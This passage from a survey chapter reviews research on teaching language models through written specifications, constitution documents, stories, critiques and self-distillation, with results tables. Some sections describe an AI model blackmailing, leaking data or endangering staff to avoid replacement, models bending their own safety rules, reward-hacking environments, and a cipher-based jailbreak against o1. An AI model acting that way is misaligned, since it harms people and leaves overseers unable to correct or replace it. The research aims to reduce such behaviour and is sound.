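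In an example OpenAI gives from its reasoning model o1, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for a pornographic site without the police being able to trace the payment, and tells the model to respond without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the trick, cites the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. Its reasoning shows that the request falls under a rule, but not why OpenAI has the rule. This is closer to the help desk example's rule on its own than to the rule given with its reason.

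OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, while wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones. It also reported that o1 generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 differs from those models in many ways besides its safety training, such as its ability to reason at length about any question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policies.

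Later researchers have adapted the method. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied missing concrete policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding, and built a training set of about 1,000 examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used stronger reasoning models to write policy-based reasoning for weaker student models. It attributes unsafe behaviour that survives this training to the underlying base model. OpenAI itself wrote in 2026 that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution, because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

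### Identical cheese, different values

Because a model can learn to produce the right outputs for unintended reasons, researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme tried teaching the specification first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. The model sees demonstrations of the behaviour only after this stage.

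In the simplest experiment, a model learned from chats to state preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or a taste in cheese that reflects no wider value. The chats fit all three explanations equally well, just as ten refusals to open a spouse's email fit more than one rule.

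Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability reason then preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American culture reason endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

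This is the language-model version of the experiment in which agents chose by colour or shape according to the explanations they had learned to predict. In Hase and Bansal's scheme, the documents act as a prior, which ordinary gradient updates build into the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{base}}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{documents}\ }\;\theta_{\text{spec}}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{cheese chats}\ }\;\theta_{\text{final}}$$

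Both runs use the same loss in the last stage but start it from different weights. Many settings of the weights would fit the cheese chats, and a short series of small updates will probably end at one close to where it started.

The experiment has a strong control, because every copy trained on the same kind of documents and the results differed in line with the reasons those documents gave. But the documents alone may have taught the model to like affordable things, with the cheese demonstrations adding little. Li and colleagues checked this by training copies on the documents and general chats but not the cheese demonstrations. These copies generalised less well than those trained on both documents and demonstrations, so the demonstrations did contribute. It is less clear whether the link between cheese and the value mattered, which could be tested with documents that promote affordability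 without mentioning cheese.

### An email agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct. In their test scenarios, the model was a company's email agent and learned from its messages that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking company information or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were much simpler conversations, with one user message and one reply.

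The specification for this experiment gave reasons for not clinging to survival or to a goal. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The baseline was modelled on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. It used the same kind of conversations, with a chain of thought that reasoned from the specification, but no documents beforehand. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

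| Model | Starting rate | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations came close to these results on their own. For both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without a chain of thought also worked better than training only on demonstrations with one. This could help developers who monitor a model's chain of thought for misconduct and don't want to train it directly, because the model might learn to write only what looks good.

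The advantage over the baseline was large for Qwen2.5 but only seven percentage points for Qwen3. It also shrank with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. The documents helped at every size, and models trained with them needed about 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar results. At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 trained on demonstrations with reasoning caught up, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. These runs used only one random seed each.

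The reduction in data also covers only demonstrations, not the 41 million tokens of documents. The method may still be worthwhile for a developer with few good demonstrations, but it offers less to one who has plenty and plans a long stage of reasoning training. Li and colleagues accept that the method might not keep its advantage in that case. Since both versions nearly reached zero, only a harder test could show whether a difference remained.

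The specification also addressed the same temptation that the test presented. The format was new to the model, which had to find the threat in a long series of emails and use tools, but the model had already trained on many documents about why an AI system should accept being replaced. The results show that reasons can carry over from documents and short chats to an agent's actions, but not whether reasons about self-preservation would also help prevent other misconduct, such as fraud.

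### More reasons or more rules

Anyone writing a specification has limited space, which they can use to explain the existing rules or add new ones. Li and colleagues compared these choices using three specifications that shared the same five core rules.

- The Rules Spec stated each rule and what it required, without further explanation.
- The Value-Augmented Spec added the values and motives behind each rule.
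- The Rule-Augmented Spec divided each rule into many subrules, and was as long as the version with reasons.

Each specification had its own documents and chain-of-thought demonstrations, and the amount of training text was the same for all three. Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the Rules Spec, so the experiment also gives some support to using detailed rules.

The clearest difference was in policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often they found it.

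| Model | Rules only | With subrules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

This is evidence against the worry that explaining a rule gives a learner more to argue with. The models trained on rules alone bent them most often, like the trainee who decides that handing over a password doesn't count as opening an account. A model that has learned that a rule exists to protect people has less room to use the rule to justify harming them. With Qwen3, though, subrules worked almost as well as reasons.

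The comparison favours both longer specifications, because the amount of training text was equal and documents about the short Rules Spec had less material to cover and probably repeated more of it. Length can't explain why reasons worked better than subrules, because those two specifications were equally long. But the text added to give reasons also encouraged the model to follow the rules, and subrules might work better with the same encouragement.

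This result partly conflicts with that of Khursheed, Morris and Roger, who found that adding reasons to rules made little difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reasons were substantial and appeared in many different documents. A single sentence attached to a rule may be too little to change what the model learns.

### Why documents taught the constitution better than chats

Kutasov and colleagues found that models learn their specification better from documents about it than from questions and answers. They wrote several sets of documents about Claude's constitution and converted each set into chats. In a typical chat, a user asked a reasonable question about the assistant's values, and the assistant answered with a lightly reworded version of the document. They then trained separate models on the document and chat versions of each set.

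Every type of document scored higher than its chat version on tests of whether the model could recall the constitution and avoid inventing things about it. On open-ended questions about values, the difference was much smaller, with documents slightly ahead. Those answers depend more on how the model behaves in conversation, which chats usually teach.

Kutasov and colleagues have a plausible explanation, though they say they don't fully understand the result. A model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, then learns from chats how to use them. If it trains on a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about the constitution, it could learn the facts, but it could also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this topic. Both changes would lower the loss, as in the Ed Sheeran example.

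The documents that worked best resembled ordinary text from the internet, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Documents that described Claude, or AI systems in general, as following the constitution worked less well. To get enough variety, Claude invented about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents of each subtype, and a fresh instance reviewed and rewrote them.

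Some of the documents could be neutral or critical, because real discussion of a constitution would be. But whenever one quoted Claude or described something it had said, the words had to follow the constitution, in case the model learned to imitate bad examples. *Negation Neglect* supports this precaution, since it found that models trained on documents warning against misconduct still learned to misbehave.

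A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. In these experiments, models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. But the models with the most document training tended to do well on all three, so the correlation doesn't show that recall caused better conduct. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and later chat training did not remove the difference.

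### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model facing a dramatic dilemma may treat it as the start of a story and continue it the way such stories usually go. Many stories about AI end badly, so the researchers trained models on new ones in which an AI system acts in line with Claude's constitution. Training on just 14 million tokens of this fiction substantially reduced misconduct on the honeypots, even though the stories weren't written around blackmail or the other test scenarios.

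The researchers later added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the documents about the constitution, which reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories showed the character's reasoning through narration. In many of them, the AI system set healthy boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm during difficult but ordinary conversations. With a large and carefully made collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

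These figures don't show whether documents work better or worse than the difficult-advice data. The rates for that data were averages over three honeypots for a released model, whereas here the researchers trained a base model, one that had only been pretrained, on the documents and then gave it a small amount of general chat training.

Larger collections worked better. Training on one collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The smaller collections differed slightly in content from the larger ones, so size may not explain the whole trend.

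The stories are weaker evidence that giving reasons helps than that good examples help. The narration explains why the character acts well, and Kutasov and colleagues included it for that purpose. But they also say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI system might have worked. A researcher could test whether the reasons matter by replacing the character's reasoning with other narration of the same length and leaving the actions unchanged.

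### Whether the gains last

A company usually trains a model with RL after these stages, and the RL could undo what the documents taught. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on documents about the constitution, followed by general fine-tuning, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about Claude's values. All four then went through RL in environments that rewarded harmlessness.

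The conduct of the versions that started with documents continued to improve during RL. The baseline improved too, but it didn't catch up on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution or on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the document training and RL reinforce each other. They have used these techniques in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, although those models' training also changed in other ways.

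RL raised the models' recall of the constitution but did not improve their alignment scores on open-ended questions. The researchers can't explain this.

The RL in this experiment also rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described. Much of a company's RL instead rewards finished programming tasks or correct answers, and some of those environments accidentally reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in those environments. The experiment shows that the gains persist through RL that reinforces them, which is a much easier test.

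Work outside Anthropic supports the broader idea that text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. In alignment pretraining, developers add examples of AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data, or remove examples of them behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues argued in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that accounts of misbehaving AI can make a model more likely to misbehave, and that accounts of good behaviour can make it less likely to. Three papers on pretraining tested both methods, and each found that adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. This favours Anthropic's approach of writing new documents over trying to remove the internet's science fiction from the training data, but it doesn't show how much explanation the good examples need to include.

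## Criticism in words: revising, conditioning and predicting

A critique is text about one particular attempt by the learner, unlike a specification, which developers write before a model has done anything. A critique identifies what is wrong with the attempt and often what to change, whereas a score only rates it.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A model had to find 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2007 and have the largest possible sum of cubes. It correctly made one integer 38 and the rest 1, and calculated that 38³ is 54,872. Adding 1,969 for the ones should have given 56,841, but the model got 57,841, added 1,969 again to reach 59,810, and then answered 59,110. A larger model acting as critic replied that the choice of integers was right, that the error was only in the arithmetic,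 and that 54,872 + 1,969 is 56,841.

If RL rewards only correct answers, this attempt scores 0, the same as a page of nonsense. The update makes the whole solution less likely, including the sound choice of 38. The critique separates the good reasoning from the bad sum, but it leaves out the double addition and the miscopied digit, and it gives away the answer.

Scores can also hide the difference between faults. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct but long-winded response and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8.

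### Better second attempts, ordinary first ones

The obvious way to use critiques is in conversation. The model makes an attempt $y$ at a question $x$, a critic writes a critique $c$, and the model writes a revision $y'$. RL then rewards both attempts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)+R(x,y')\big],\qquad y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\quad y'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,c)$$

But users want a good answer the first time, and a deployed model usually has no critic. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the critic, and compared its single attempts with those of a model trained by ordinary RL. The tasks included logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, finding the shortest path through a grid, finding each cell's distance to the nearest zero in a grid of ones and zeros, and competition mathematics (MATH500).

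| Task | Before training | RL on single attempts | RL with critiques: first attempt | RL with critiques: second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.6% |
| Distance to zero | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 69.2% |

On three of the four tasks, the critiques improved the first attempt no more than the reward alone had. The model learned to use criticism but not to avoid the mistakes that prompted it. The distance task is a striking exception, perhaps because single attempts at it almost never earned a reward to begin with.

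The objective explains the general pattern. Rewarding the revision makes good answers more likely when a critique is in the prompt, but it doesn't require $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the distribution of first attempts, to incorporate the critique's content. Song and colleagues note that the objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced the critique.

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, found much the same at Google DeepMind. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on olympiad problems in conversations of up to four turns with a teacher model that knew the answer. The trained model's first answers were about as good as those of a model trained on single attempts with a similar budget, but it outperformed that model as conversations went on. This ability to use correction carried over from mathematics to programming,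 and using a stronger teacher during training made little difference.

To improve first attempts, the critique has to enter the loss differently. Developers have tried three arrangements of the same texts:

| Method | Loss | What the model learns to write in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Revise, then imitate | $-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)$ | The corrected solution, given only the question |
| Condition on the feedback | $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c)$ | The flawed solution, given the question and the critique |
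| Predict the critique | $-\log p_\theta(c\mid x,y)$ | The critique, given the question and the flawed solution |

Each method could help because of what the critiques contain, or because a stronger model wrote them and the learner acquired some of that model's knowledge. Few of the experiments completely separate these two explanations.

### Revising the answer and imitating the revision

Bai and colleagues (2022) used this method in the first stage of *Constitutional AI*, before the preference model and RL. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. The content of the critiques may not have mattered much, since large models produced equally harmless revisions without writing a critique first.

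In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had a model write several revisions of each of its summaries, using comments that people had written on them. They then fine-tuned the model on the revision that best took the comments into account.

In the sum-of-cubes example, the training text would be the question followed by the new solution, which ends in 56,841 and mentions neither the first attempt nor the critique. Like the hinted answer in STaR, the critique is removed after the learner has used it to write the solution. The critique may also do the hard part for the learner, which first wrote 56,861 in its second attempt and then changed it to the critic's total.

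Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much revising adds to imitation. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 35.2% on eight reasoning tests after fine-tuning on its own correct revisions, compared with 34.3% after fine-tuning on its own correct first attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 59.5% and 54.8%. RL with only a reward for correct answers beat both methods on both models.

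Their own method, Critique-GRPO, combines revision with RL. When all of a model's first attempts at a problem fail, it revises them with the help of critiques. RL then trains on the first attempts together with some of the revisions, treating each revision as a direct answer to the original question. Zhang and colleagues varied how much the critique told the model:

| Feedback on failed attempts | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
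|---|---|---|
| None (RL on first attempts only) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "Incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

About two-fifths of the improvement came from giving the model a verdict without explanation and a chance to try again. The step-by-step critique added the rest. It helped more than giving the model the right answer, so leaked answers can't explain the whole gain. The comparison is flawed because the critic's verdict also set the reward in the version with full critiques, whereas the other versions set it by checking answers against a key.

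The critiques did not need to come from a stronger model. Those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write critiques brought Qwen2.5-7B-Base to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% for GPT-4o's critiques and 46.8% for those of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques. This is the best evidence that the content of criticism can improve first attempts.

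How the update uses the revisions also matters. Adding one randomly chosen revision per problem raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base only from 42.7% to 43.3%, and choosing better revisions brought it to 44.0%. Most of the gain appeared only when the researchers gave extra weight to tokens in the revisions to which the model had assigned low probability. A good revision consists mostly of text the model would have written anyway, and these few tokens are where the revision differs from the model's usual output.

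### Conditioning on the feedback

Luo and colleagues put the feedback in front of the question and train the model to write the attempt that received it. In the example, the model receives the comment about the faulty addition and the question, and learns to produce the solution that ends in 59,110. The update raises the probability of this wrong answer in a context that contains the criticism. Other attempts are trained with praise in front of the question. When the model is in use, the developer puts praise in front of every question.

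If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $c^+$ is praise, a model that learned this perfectly would follow

$$p(y\mid x,c^+)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c^+\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the original model adds correctly in 30% of its solutions, and the critic praises 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions then make up 79% of the praised ones (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)), so the model would be right 79% of the time when its prompt contained praise.

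Luo and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. For each mathematics problem, they used one correct and one incorrect attempt, with feedback from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from fine-tuning on correct attempts. In further rounds, the model answered with praise in its prompt, GPT-5-nano wrote feedback on the new answers, and the model trained on the results. These rounds raised the score to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for RL using scores from GPT-5-nano.

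The same model supplied the words and the scores, so neither method had a better teacher. A tie gives little reason to think the words taught anything extra. But much of the feedback was general, such as "Correct and clear", which adds little to a score. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano write each piece of feedback in two styles, a casual user's and a professional reviewer's. In a smaller-scale setup, reviewer-style feedback led to 35.3% and user-style feedback to 32.8%. Since one model wrote both, this difference must come from the text.

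The model did learn to connect feedback with answers. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* had little such effect, probably because they never varied and ignoring them didn't make the model's predictions worse. In Luo and colleagues' data, each problem had a better and a worse attempt with different feedback, so a model that ignored the feedback would predict both attempts less well. The two tests aren't equivalent, however, because Luo and colleagues always put some feedback in the prompt, whereas users in *Negation Neglect* could ask about a story without a warning in the prompt.

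That dependence on the prompt is a drawback for teaching conduct. A model trained on misconduct with criticism attached may behave well when the prompt contains praise, but it has also been trained to produce the misconduct, and another prompt could bring it out. Praise can also have side effects. When some of the praise was for concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter in later rounds and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

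### Predicting the critique

In the last arrangement, the model is trained to predict the critique. A model that adds badly will give 56,841 a low probability in the critique, and one that can't tell a good choice of integers from a bad one can't confidently predict whether approval or objection comes next. Lowering the loss on the critique therefore exercises some of the abilities needed to solve the problem. The odd-one-out agents learned in a similar way when they predicted why each choice had been right or wrong.

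In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models only to write critiques, then tested them on answering questions directly. They used 50,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with existing solutions of uneven quality. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the solutions correct. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the original solutions, on solutions that GPT-4o had approved, and on GPT-4o's own solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

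| Model | Before training | SFT on GPT-4o's solutions | Best SFT result | Critique fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Critique training beat the best SFT result by 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Having GPT-4o as a teacher can't fully explain these gains, because its critiques taught more than its solutions did. The choice of critic still mattered. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.0%, five points below the result with GPT-4o's critiques but slightly above the result with GPT-4o's solutions. Length doesn't explain the gains either, since shorter critiques gave 55.2%. Wang, Yue and Chen found mistakes in about a fifth of a sample of 50 critiques.

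A critique of a wrong solution often contains much of the right one, as in the sum-of-cubes example, so these models may have learned from corrections as well as from diagnoses. The experiment also had no control with mismatched critiques.

Other researchers have had less success with the method. Zhang and colleagues found that critique fine-tuning beat SFT by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but fell 2.0 points behind it on Qwen3-8B. They trained on only about 4,000 problems, which may be part of the reason. When Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's brief feedback as the target, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%, although the same kind of feedback had been good enough to condition on. A prediction target apparently needs detail, because a model can learn to write "Correct and clear" without learning much mathematics.

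Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had models criticise their own solutions instead of using a stronger writer. They kept only the critiques whose verdict was right according to an answer key, and compared fine-tuning on these with fine-tuning on an equal number of the models' own correct solutions. Averaged over four tests, the models trained on critiques scored higher, by 0.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters (42.5% to 41.7%), 2.6 points at 7 billion (61.7% to 59.1%) and 1.2 points at 14 billion (69.8% to 68.6%).

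These gains are much smaller than most of the gains from GPT-4o's critiques. GPT-4o may not explain the difference, because these models had already trained on long reasoning traces and had less to gain. The results suggest that writing critiques teaches something that copying solutions doesn't, even when the critic knows no more than the learner.

Song and colleagues add critique prediction to RL. The model makes its attempts as before, and on each one it also trains to predict what the critic wrote:

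$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and treated the attempt $y$ as fixed, so that the model couldn't lower this loss by making mistakes that are easy to criticise. The accuracy of first attempts rose from 35.2% to 88.0% on the logic puzzles and from 38.4% to 90.5% on finding the shortest path. The gain in mathematics was smaller, from 52.3% to 56.7%. The method also worked on a test of story writing, which has no answer key. Another model's ratings of the first drafts rose from 6.4 to 8.4 out of 10.

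Both versions of the model had the same critic and could read its critiques between attempts, but only one had to predict them. This is good evidence that the training objective caused the improvement, and it fits the earlier finding that explanations work better as targets than as inputs.

Song and colleagues suggest that prediction helps because rewards are rare at first. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. That is about 17 attempts at the logic puzzles' starting success rate of 5.8%, and 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. A critique, however, gives the model something to learn from after every failure. Their proof covers a simplified model early in training, so it supports this explanation but does not settle it.

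It is harder to tell how much of the gain depends on the critic knowing more than the learner. The critic had almost 30 times as many parameters, and its critiques included hints and corrections. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a bare "correct" or "incorrect", first attempts improved much less, but they tested this on their other method, a form of self-distillation, and not on critique prediction.

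### Teaching the grader instead of the model

Most of these experiments used mathematics or puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Conduct has no set of correct answers to check against, and people who can judge it well have limited time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) looked for ways to get more out of a small number of expert comments. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model wrote a detailed assessment of each piece of work and scored it.

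The expert's words go to a grader, not to the model being trained. The grader is a second copy of that model, and it scores the thousands of responses that RL requires. If the sum-of-cubes critique were used this way, it would teach the grader to check additions, and the learner would only receive lower scores for solutions with addition errors. The principles in Constitutional AI's preference stage reach the learner just as indirectly.

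If the grader is weak, the learner soon finds responses that the grader rates highly and the expert doesn't. To counter this, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on the expert's assessments, ran RL for a few hundred steps, collected new assessments of the learner's latest work, and repeated. They measured the learner's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 assessments.

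For Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned graders recovered all of that improvement with a tenth of the assessments. For Qwen3-8B, they recovered all of it with a third of the assessments, or about 80% with as little as a twentieth. Putting the expert's advice in the grader's prompt instead took fewer resources but recovered at most about 35%. For Haiku, this was no better than the original grader with no advice.

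When Ye and Benton trained a grader for Qwen3-8B on the expert's scores alone, the learner began to exploit it within 200 steps in every round. Graders that learned to write full assessments were far harder to exploit with the same number of samples. A version trained on the expert's comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

The same expert supplied the words and the scores, so its strength can't explain why the words worked better. But one grader wrote out its reasons before scoring, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning first. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may disagree with one another more than a single Claude model's judgments vary.

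## Training a model to match its own corrected judgement

RL with critiques teaches a model to revise well, but it usually improves first attempts no more than RL with the reward alone. One remedy is to train the model to predict the critique. Another is self-distillation, which relies on the model's existing ability to use criticism in its prompt. The model is given its own attempt along with the feedback, and training moves the probabilities it assigns without the feedback towards those it assigns with it.

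### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

In the version that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, one model plays two roles. As the student, it writes an attempt $y$ at a question $x$. As the teacher, it has the question and some feedback $c$ in its prompt, but it doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and assigns probabilities to every possible next token at each position. The loss measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

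$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the model ignore feedback.

The resulting update looks like the one in RL, except that each possible token $v$ at each position gets its own credit. Standard RL gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average over several attempts at the problem:

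$$A_t(v)=\ln\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad A=R-\bar R$$

In the sum-of-cubes solution, the model wrote 57,841 instead of 56,841. If the model gives the wrong digit a probability of 0.6 without the critique and 0.1 with it, the credit for that digit is ln(0.1/0.6), about −1.8. If the right digit goes from 0.4 to 0.9, its credit is ln(0.9/0.4), about +0.8. The choice of 38 is just as probable with the critique as without it, so its credit is zero.

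In standard RL, if two of eight attempts were correct, every token in this failed attempt would get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight had failed, every token would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Hübotter and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B. A user asked for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote one. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its code with this feedback, its predictions changed mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, although nobody had shown it a corrected program.

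Unlike the formula, the actual training runs use a symmetric measure of distance instead of KL and compare only the 100 or so most likely tokens. They also keep the teacher from changing as fast as the student. When the two changed together, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 50.6% for one that could move only a limited distance from the original model.

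### Training on the revised answer

Song and colleagues use the same idea with a different target. Their model writes a revision $y'$ after reading the critique, and training makes that revision more or less likely as a first answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,c)}\big[(R(x,y')-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. Each revision then gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions instead, each would get 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing.

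After self-distillation, first attempts succeeded on 80.2% of the logic puzzles and 83.0% of the shortest-path problems. These rates were far higher than after RL with critiques alone but slightly lower than with critique prediction. On story writing, self-distillation scored higher than critique prediction, 8.8 out of 10 compared with 8.4.

The two forms of self-distillation handle bad feedback differently. If a critique misleads Song and colleagues' model into a wrong revision, the low reward makes that revision less likely. The loss function used by Hübotter and colleagues contains no reward, so training reinforces any change the feedback caused in the model's predictions, whether good or bad. They acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

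### Early results on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method, self-distillation, mainly on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The teacher's prompt contained one of the model's successful attempts at the same problem if there was one, and otherwise the error message from the failed attempt. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy. Standard RL raised this to 41.2%, and self-distillation raised it to 48.8%. Self-distillation reached 41.2% with a quarter as many generated answers as standard RL.

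Both the feedback and the finer credit seemed to contribute. When the researchers averaged the credit over all the tokens in each answer, self-distillation still beat standard RL, but by less. In shorter runs, error messages alone gave 39.9%, successful attempts alone 42.6%, and the two together 48.3%.

The method depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. The smallest Qwen3 models gained little over standard RL, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation.

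### New problems

The 48.8% result came from runs in which the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the evaluation used all of them. A model could therefore score well by learning the solutions to these particular problems.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* by splitting the problems into equal training and test sets. They trained three models four times with each method, for 200 steps each time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

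| Model | Standard RL, unseen problems | Self-distillation, unseen problems | Self-distillation, training problems with unseen test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The programs the models learned to write were mostly correct, since they also passed test cases not used in training. But the models didn't improve on other problems. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem after self-distillation than after standard RL.

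These results are consistent with the original ones. Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods after 80 steps, and at that point self-distillation was ahead on the training problems here too. Standard RL overtook it on the Qwen3 models after about 160 steps.

Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar result on science questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time, either one of four sciences or tool use, and tested it on the others. Self-distillation on any of the sciences lowered accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while standard RL raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. But when they trained the model on tool use, self-distillation did slightly better than standard RL in the other domains.

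Sometimes the goal is to learn one particular problem well. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one very hard programming problem at a time until it found a solution. Self-distillation succeeded within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping past feedback in the prompt. A teaching practice must also prepare the pupil to solve the next problem.

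### A reference solution the teacher hardly uses

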